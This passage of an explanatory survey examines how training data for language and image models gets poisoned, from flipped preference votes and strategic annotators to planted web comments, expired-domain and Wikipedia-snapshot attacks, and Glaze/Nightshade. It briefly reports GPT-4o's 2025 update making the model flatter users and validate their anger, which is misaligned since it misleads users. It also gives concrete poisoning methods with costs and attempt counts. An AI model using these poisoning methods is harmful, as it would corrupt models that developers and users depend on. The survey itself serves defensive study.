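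The part of the bound that depends on η does not shrink with more data, unlike the error from independent flips. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) describe the near-linear rate as optimal under uniform coverage, and they obtain the same near-linear and square-root rates when several agents learn together.

A trigger phrase that never appears in honest prompts is like the sticker in the earlier backdoor example. Uniform coverage fails for any feature that depends on the phrase, so the first guarantee does not apply.

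Other work limits the number of flips instead of their fraction. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that receives one comparison per round. After seeing each honest choice, an adversary may reverse it, up to C times in K rounds. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall over all the rounds. For average reward, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main terms are

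d√K + dC.

With 10 features and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000, and 250 flips add 2,500. With ten million rounds, the first term rises to about 31,600 but the flips still add 2,500, so a fixed number of lies adds less per round as the number of rounds grows.

The method gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly explored features, and sets each weight before the vote arrives. It requires a known upper limit on C and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The penalty also rises if the developer cares about rare bad outcomes. When the goal is to improve the worst 5% of results, the term for flips is 20 times as large and the clean term about 4.5 times.

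### Random, feature-dependent and clear-cut flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares several patterns of lying in simulations with known true preferences. It represents preferences as a vector of feature weights, whose direction determines which replies rank higher and whose length determines how strongly people prefer them.

They reversed choices at random, or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, at rates from 10% to 40%. In a third test, they reversed 5% or 10% of the choices, all on clear-cut pairs with a lead of at least 3.5. Their own method, RW-DPO, estimates how reliable each comparison is and can reverse one that strongly contradicts the rest. The table gives average errors, with angles in radians.

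| Method | Random flips, total error | Random flips, angle | Feature-dependent flips, total error | Feature-dependent flips, angle | Clear-cut flips, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.092 |
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.078 |

Robust DPO reduced the total error but left the angle almost unchanged, so it mostly corrected how strong the preferences were rather than which replies they favoured. Feature-dependent flips turned the learned preferences much further from the truth than random flips did, and none of the methods in the table corrected much of that shift.

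Lies about clear-cut pairs were the easiest to find. RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the honest choices. Lies about close pairs are much harder to detect. Luo and colleagues prove that, if honest and reversed choices are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test based on one vote is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^lead), even when it uses the true rewards. This error rate is 3% for a lead of 3.5 and 27% for a lead of 1.

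They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons, but flipped the labels only at random. At a 30% flip rate, a separate reward model scored robust DPO's replies higher than those of a model trained on the original labels 40.0% of the time, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO and 55.1% for RW-DPO. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed choices, so it was far less precise than in the simulations. It is still unknown how well it would resist a real annotator with an agenda.

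### Honest disagreement

Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, counting ambiguous choices as well as incorrect ones. A developer who treated all of this noise as corruption would be treating some differences in taste as errors.

Suppose 70% of votes favour detailed replies and 30% favour brief ones. All annotators may share the same mild preference for detail, with a reward gap of 0.85 in the Bradley–Terry model. Alternatively, 70% may always want detail and 30% may always want brevity, or everyone may prefer detail and 30% may be lying. With one vote per pair and no record of who voted, developers can't tell these cases apart. If they set η, the assumed fraction of corrupted votes, to 30% and discard the comparisons that fit worst, they are likely to discard an honest minority's votes first.

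A developer can use each annotator's voting record to distinguish annotators with a mild preference, who each vote both ways, from a consistent minority or consistent liars. To distinguish the minority from the liars, the developer needs other evidence, such as payment records or signs of coordination.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty, because people's judgements are subjective and may change from day to day. Its method averages several votes on each pair and discourages the model from being confident when the votes are nearly even. With only one vote per pair, the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer adds uncertainty by hand.

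### Strategic annotators

An annotator may also have an honest opinion but exaggerate it to gain more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models each annotator as having a true set of weights on features. A strategic annotator votes as if they had different weights. Their votes are statistically identical to those of an honest person who holds the exaggerated view, so no test of the votes alone can expose them.

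Suppose five annotators weight a reply's warmth at −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.2, so a model that serves the group should be less warm. The last annotator now votes as if their weight were 5. On pairs that differ by one unit of warmth, they choose the warmer reply 99% of the time instead of 88%. This changes only about 2% of the group's votes, but it raises the average weight to 0.4, so a method that averages the five estimates makes the model warmer.

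Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make an existing method of this kind perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result from voting theory, implies that such a method must in general either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. With k annotators, its worst-case benefit to the group is at most 1/k of the best achievable, or a tenth for ten annotators.

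They avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others and by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. In the example, the median is −1 whether the last annotator reports 2 or 5, so exaggerating doesn't change the result.

The remaining incentive to lie shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. It also depends on how well each annotator's own comparisons cover all the features, a stronger requirement than covering only the best behaviour. Under further assumptions, the loss to the group is at most proportional to

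√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring a coverage constant in the second term. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. A developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant.

The guarantee also applies only to annotators acting individually. Someone who controls three of the five accounts can set the median, so this method needs the same identity checks that a crowdsourcing platform needs.

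### Votes from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with an ordinary chatbot account. The attacker writes prompts and votes on replies, but the model writes the replies. The attacker must therefore phrase prompts so that the model sometimes produces the desired falsehood, and vote for it when it appears. This attacker is weaker than one who writes whole examples, but no label-noise model covers the attack because the attacker controls the prompts.

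The researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the data to find out how much preference training could teach a model. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples, 10% of which promoted false claims about invented creatures. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. The two success rates are an upper limit for an attacker with an ordinary account.

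Hillel and colleagues report that an attacker limited to prompts and votes could plant false facts with a few hundred interactions. The attack also worked for insecure coding habits and fake financial news, and under both DPO and a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. In a product with millions of users, a few hundred votes would be far less than 10% of the feedback. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows. Hillel and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that a larger dataset would dilute their attack, but Souly and colleagues' experiments did not involve votes.

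User feedback can also make a model worse without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

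OpenAI's evaluations had mostly looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of votes as the training, so it had the same bias towards agreeable replies. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

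## People who plant content on the web

Anyone who runs a website or can comment on one may be able to add text to a model's pretraining data without dealing with the developer. State propagandists, anti-AI protesters and companies promoting their products have reasons to try. Few of them can remove or overwrite other people's text, and none controls the crawlers and filters that determine what reaches a model.

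### Propaganda in a public archive

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites whose operators have used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls it almost certain that the operators want to influence language models. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's English-language site and found 37 as of November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

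Nobody has shown that a model learned from these pages. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. They could test it on older material by giving it an article's first sentence and checking whether it continued with the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl holds | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
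| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A news site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| News sites from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty page shells in every page checked | No |
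| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, one almost word for word |

Glassbridge's articles failed because of web design. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

A model that can recite the RT article has almost certainly trained on a copy of it, but it may not repeat the article's claims when a user asks about biolabs. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models train on a great deal of text that they can't recite. DFRLab takes the result as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model, and Meta's filters may have removed those pages.

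### Protesters

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, recruits website owners and supplies links for them to hide in their pages. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), these links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. According to the project's website, its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register* that they work for major US AI companies. It is unclear how many sites have joined, or whether developers can easily filter out the code.

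AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum created the same month had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd falsehoods for AI companies to collect. After one coordinated effort, the search engine DuckDuckGo for a while displayed an AI summary saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit says it has taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire.

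### Text that a chatbot only looks up

The DuckDuckGo error probably came from web retrieval rather than training. Many chatbots and search engines retrieve web pages when a user asks a question and write an answer from them, so a false page can change the answer without changing the model.

In the best-documented case, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a joke article on his own website in February 2026. It ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presents the episode as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data.

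The details suggest that the chatbots retrieved the article rather than trained on it. Developers do not normally crawl, filter, train and release a new model within a day. Germain also found that the chatbots seemed to give the article more weight for a while after he added a line saying it was not satire. An edit can't affect a model that has already finished training. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in the topic was flat, which made it easy for one page to dominate. When another journalist published a rival ranking, the chatbot she tested still named Germain, who by then had several pages repeating his claim.

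Most of the evidence about commercial manipulators also concerns retrieval. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes companies that influence answers about health products and retirement accounts. He cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions drew on a blog post in which a company ranked its own product first. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* story about a fake fitness tracker that fooled chatbots in China.

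Learning guarantees do not cover retrieval, because the model does not learn from the pages it retrieves. The relevant corruption rate is the share of false pages among those retrieved for one question, and on an obscure topic it can be 100%. A company can immediately block a bad site from its search results, but removing what a model has learned from that site may require retraining. A page used in retrieval can also become training data if a crawler later collects it for the next model.

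### From a posted comment to the training corpus

The 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus that Graf and colleagues estimated for a planted comment is the product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first factor is the share of crawled pages that have comments. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the main text of the page. The third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters, which is the product of three pass rates. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of pages, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest.

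An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would need about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts on randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting software.

The figure depends heavily on how the attacker works. Someone who tries only pages with comments needs about 6,300 attempts. Someone who tries random pages but never creates an account needs about 820,000, because only 23% of pages with comments accept anonymous posts. All three figures start from pages already in a crawl, so they don't account for the chance that the next crawl misses the page or that a moderator deletes the comment first. They are also based on one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

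Advertisements don't work as a way to plant text in training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost all the slots were empty because advertisements, like Glassbridge's articles, load through JavaScript. When they ran the JavaScript on 10,000 pages, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and the little text that appeared on the page itself came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

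Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, this step removed backdoors much more reliably than propaganda. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger in a set of harmful exchanges survived in 6.7%, but false claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Testing comments against published filters before posting them may not help an attacker much. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the rewritten comments did not pass significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so the wording of one comment may matter less than the page it is on. The experiment did not test an attacker who uses the filters to choose pages.

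### Adding text without removing any

These attackers write whole passages, so no label-noise model fits. They also leave the honest text in place, so nasty noise is a stronger model than necessary.

Huber contamination fits Poison Fountain well, because Poison Fountain's links supply one document after another from a source that doesn't depend on the honest data. It also fits a script that posts variations on one message. Malicious noise is the safer model for Pravda and the Reddit forum, because Pravda's operators can follow the news and respond to what others have published, and the forum's members build on each other's posts.

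A planted comment leaves the article above it in place, so it is more accurate to count each passage as an example and treat the comment as an addition. If each page counted as one example, the comment would resemble nasty noise, because the commenter picks a page and changes it. Treating comments as additions would be wrong if they made honest pages fail the filters, since the attacker could then delete pages by commenting on them. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages passed with planted comments and 7.2% with the original ones, a difference they do not consider significant.

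The filters limit the attacker's control over the corrupted data. The arbitrary distribution in Huber contamination should describe the documents that survive filtering, which will have a larger share of fluent false claims and a smaller share of gibberish than the documents the attacker posted. The theorem still applies because it allows any distribution, but a developer can't assume that the filters remove poison at random.

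### Expired domains and timed edits

Some web attackers can choose which examples to corrupt. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it.

Split-view poisoning affects image datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer can use the captions to choose which domains to buy, but can't change them.

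Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The buyer of the expired addresses has seen the data and replaced chosen examples from the dataset that the maintainers compiled, which is nasty noise. A user could instead count the new images as additions, since the expired addresses would otherwise have returned nothing, and that would make the attack strong malicious noise. But the owner of a working site, or someone who breaks into it, can also replace its images, so nasty noise is the safer assumption.

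The second attack, frontrunning, exploits the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly releases for download. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit stays in a snapshot permanently if the snapshot is taken first. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expect rate limits and bans to keep real attackers well below these figures.

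In the corpus that Graf and colleagues studied, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of all documents, far less than the 0.13% that comments could reach. However, an editor can choose the article, read it first and delete true statements, so this attack must also be modeled as nasty noise.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two datasets they checked. By their paper's May 2024 revision, the maintainers of six image datasets had published cryptographic hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool could check them. However, in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no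 hashes.

For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the revision does not report a fix.

### False beliefs without a trigger

Propagandists and advertisers usually want a model to repeat a claim to everyone, so they don't need a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of attack by poisoning the pretraining data with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence when the sentence favoured the attacker's choice. The table gives the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, for two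 shares of poisoned tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.001% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning on clean data removed more of the effect from the larger models. After this tuning, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference in the largest model. These results used texts formatted as chats. Without the chat formatting, which made the texts look less like real comments, the effect in the largest tuned model was −0.3 points.

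Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences survived tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger, so this finding does not settle what happens in them. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that larger models are more susceptible, based on 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but its experiments used poisoned fine-tuning data, which web attackers rarely reach.

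Evidence of more serious harm comes from medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of the same name, in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in The Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write the false articles. In the first tests, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. The resulting models gave more harmful answers about both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

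The researchers then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate, but the researchers put them straight into the dataset, so that price does not include planting them on the web. If whole articles survived at the same rate as Graf and colleagues' comments, an attacker would need about 1.5 million attempts on random pages to get 2,000 articles into the dataset.

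The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Instruction tuning did not repair them, but checking their answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research took place.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After further training on the false posts, a model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers came from prompts that didn't mention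 arson. The false posts made up 1.76% of this training data, a far higher share than a web attacker is likely to achieve in pretraining.

A second experiment suggests that asking a model directly about a planted claim is an unreliable way to measure the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. Asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. A guessing game that relied on the same models' yes-or-no answers picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds. In two models given a lower dose, facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices in the game.

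### Where milder noise models mislead

Random classification noise badly underestimates the damage done by planted text, though it may be a reasonable model of scattered typing errors. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes 100 honest accounts of a minor battle, and an attacker adds 250 false ones that all name the wrong winner. The corruption rate is 0.000025%. If this were random noise, about 0.0001% more data would make up for it, but the false accounts are 71% of the documents about the battle.

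The Massart assumption fails here once the false accounts outnumber the honest ones. At Graf and colleagues' rate, getting 101 comments to survive would take about 75,000 attempts. Obscure subjects and languages with little text online are therefore the most exposed. DFRLab makes a similar point about the biolabs story, which few non-Russian outlets covered.

On a well-covered subject, false documents are a small minority and the Massart assumption may hold, but its guarantee can still mislead because it applies to a learner that always gives the more likely answer. A language model learns how often different continuations occur and usually picks among them at random, so a claim found in 1% of the relevant documents may turn up in some of its answers. This may be one reason replacing 1% or less of the medical material was enough to do harm.

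Noise models also leave out where a document came from, which is often the best clue a developer has. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls to find text that strangers added in between.

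## Artists who use image-poisoning tools

Artists also put poisoned material on the web, but in their own pictures. They say publicly that they do this because they object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. They use two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, from a computer science lab at the University of Chicago, which has published how both work.

### How the tools change a picture

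An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. A component called a feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and style, and the generator learns which numbers go with which words. Both tools add a small change δ to a picture x so that its features resemble those of a different picture, t. They search for the δ that minimises

distance(F(x + δ), F(t)), with the visible change kept below p,

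where F is the feature extractor and p limits how much a person would notice.

Glaze protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune a generator to imitate it, which can take as few as 20 pictures. The target image t is the same picture redrawn by another model in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. Both versions have the same subject, so the change mainly affects the style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned generators on treated pictures and asked artists to compare the imitations with the originals. About 93% judged the protection successful, and 87.2% still did when only a quarter of the pictures were treated.

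Nightshade targets widely used general models. To corrupt the concept "dog", it alters a real photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of a target t, a machine-generated picture of a cat. A person still sees a dog, but the generator learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. After training on enough such pictures, the generator draws cats when users ask for dogs.

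The captions stay correct because the tools change only pixels. Captioning software is hard to fool because it relies on different features from those the tools alter. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) replaced every caption in a poisoned dataset with a machine-written one. The new captions often still named the poisoned concept, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

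### Why a rare concept is easier to corrupt

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four image generators, training one from scratch on a million pictures and continuing to train three existing ones on 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to corrupt a concept, and 50 produced a success rate of 70–80%. A cruder attack that paired cat pictures with dog captions needed 500 to 1,000. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs vary a great deal and partly cancel out one another's influence on the model, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push it towards a typical cat.

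The million-picture dataset contained an average of 2,260 pictures related to each target concept, so a hundred poisoned pictures were only 0.01% of the data but about 4% of the relevant pictures. When Shan and colleagues added more clean pictures related to a concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion, to about 2% of the related clean pictures on average. Doubling the number of dog pictures would roughly double the number of poisoned pictures needed to attack "dog", while adding a million landscapes would do little to protect it.

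Souly and colleagues found no such increase for backdoors in language models, but their trigger phrase, unlike "dog", had no clean examples in the training data to counteract the poisoned ones.

The table applies the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures. Nobody has tested the attack on a model trained from scratch at that scale.

| Concept | Related pictures | 2% of them | Share of the whole dataset |
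|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 0.00024% |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 | 0.00072% |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 0.0021% |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 0.066% |

Updating an existing model on new data may make it more vulnerable to poisoning. The three generators had already been trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept, yet about 100 poisoned pictures in the new data were enough to corrupt a concept. About 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic mention dogs. At that rate, 100,000 new pictures would include about 100 clean pictures of dogs, so 100 poisoned ones would make up about half of the new dog pictures.

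Twenty treated pictures by a single artist are 0.0000004% of a dataset of 5 billion, but they can be all of the data that someone uses to imitate that artist.

### Which model fits

Random classification noise does not fit, because the artists alter the pictures and no label is wrong. Experts who checked a random sample of captions would find a flip rate of zero and could conclude that the data were clean. No label-noise model covers altered pictures, even though the effect on the generator is arguably the same as training it on a cat labelled "dog".

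Huber contamination fits best when many artists independently post treated pictures of the same subject. The artists add their pictures to the honest ones, and they are oblivious because they choose their changes before a developer collects the data.

The treated pictures resemble one another because everyone runs the same program. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) infers that existing tools use only a small, structured part of the range of possible changes. This resemblance does not rule out Huber contamination as long as each picture is a separate draw.

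One artist's pictures may not be independent draws, because Glaze picks a target style at random for each new user and works best if the artist keeps that target for every picture. Users can also coordinate. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could agree with others on what to turn "mermaid" into. Malicious noise is the safer model in both cases.

Neither model fits an attack on one artist's style, because both assume that honest examples remain. The artist is the only source of honest examples and may replace old pictures online with treated copies. Such an attack should be modeled as total-variation noise, whose error limit for deterministic rules is 2η, the same as for nasty noise. If a quarter of the pictures are treated, the limit on a yes-or-no task is 50% error, which is no better than guessing.

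| Model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | None, because the captions are true and the pictures change |
| Huber contamination | Independent artists who add pictures of a common subject |
| Malicious noise | Artists who coordinate, or whose own pictures follow one plan |
| Total-variation noise | An artist who replaces most examples of a style |

Even the right model can underestimate the harm from these tools. If 2% of the alien pictures are treated, they make up 0.00024% of the dataset, so the Huber limit on average error is also about 0.00024%. If users request aliens as often as they appear in the data, getting every alien request wrong would add 0.012 percentage points to the average error, so the limit implies this can't happen. But the limit assumes that the generator follows the majority of its data, and image generators, like language models, may not. In the Nightshade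 experiments, a treated minority of 2% was enough to mislead an image generator.

### Downloads, but no sign of damage

Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) gives more than 5 million downloads for Glaze and 2 million for Nightshade, which came out in early 2024. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* gives almost 7 million for Glaze. Downloads are a poor guide to η because one person may download several versions and never post a treated picture, while another may post hundreds.

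No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that either tool has damaged a deployed model. The closest thing to a field test is from 2023, when Shan and colleagues uploaded Glaze-treated pictures to Scenario.gg, a commercial service that fine-tunes generators for its customers. In more than 92% of ratings, artists judged the protection successful. The test showed that Glaze could work on a system its developers did not control, but it did not measure the effect on models trained on web data.

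80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* notes that only AI developers could confirm that the tools have an effect. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted its systems to be "more robust against this type of abuse". The article takes this as a hint that the tools work, but a company may prepare for an attack that has never succeeded.

### Removing the protection

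In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 treated pictures by each of ten artists. Crowdworkers then compared its imitations with those of a generator trained on untreated pictures. The workers would prefer the imitation from treated pictures 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

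With Glaze, raters preferred the imitation trained on protected art 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software, which an artist cannot control. The best removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then uses an existing model to clean and enlarge it. This raised the median preference rate to more than 40% for each of the three tools.

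The Glaze team measured success by asking artists, who also counted an ugly imitation as successful protection. Hönig and colleagues asked crowdworkers instead, because most artists they approached did not want to help expose weaknesses in the tools. They argue that non-artists' opinions matter too, since non-artists may buy the imitations.

The developers had also criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They said, among other things, that it had little effect for artists whose styles the base model had not already learned well. Noisy upscaling does not have this weakness, as its success rate was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

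In reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method also destroys details of the artist's style, especially in faces and textured work. It released version 2.1, which resists the attack better, and compared Glaze to antivirus software, which is useful but not permanent. Hönig and colleagues counter that false confidence may lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

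Nightshade initially seemed difficult to filter out. In tests by Shan and colleagues, filters based on training loss or on the match between picture and caption each caught 47% of poisoned pictures and removed 10% of clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack. On LAION-Aesthetic, such a filter would discard about 60 million clean pictures.

A filter built for the tool does far better. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones in their tests. They ran clean pictures through the public tools to get before-and-after pairs, then trained a network to reconstruct the pattern that the tools add. LightShed flags a picture if the reconstructed pattern contains enough information, and subtracts the pattern to recover a usable picture. At that detection rate, artists would need to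 post about 500,000 poisoned pictures to get 100 past the filter.

### The developer moves last

Guarantees against Huber contamination assume that the learner knows nothing about the corrupt distribution. But a developer can download the poisoning tool and generate as many samples from that distribution as it needs, and a worst-case guarantee is too pessimistic for a developer that does this.

The Glaze Project keeps Glaze's source code private to make such countermeasures harder to design. But LightShed needs only the program's output, and some methods do not need even that. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses FLUX, a general-purpose image model, to clean pictures without training on before-and-after pairs.

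Artists can switch to a new version of Glaze or Nightshade, but they cannot change copies of their pictures that someone has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues add that a web archive may keep the old version of a picture even if the artist replaces it. An update therefore protects new pictures until someone defeats it, but older pictures remain as vulnerable as before. The Glaze Project acknowledges that future methods may expose pictures that are safe today.

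The developer has this advantage only before training. Shan and colleagues consider it impractical to make a large generator forget poisoned pictures, so the developer has little choice but to return to an earlier version. In one test, they corrupted a concept with 500 poisoned pictures, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time after they trained the model on 200,000 clean ones.

### Deterrence or damage

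Nightshade's developers present it as a deterrent. According to a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), its goal is to make training on unlicensed data more expensive so that companies pay for licences, not to "break models". The developers argue that companies can ignore opt-out lists without consequences.

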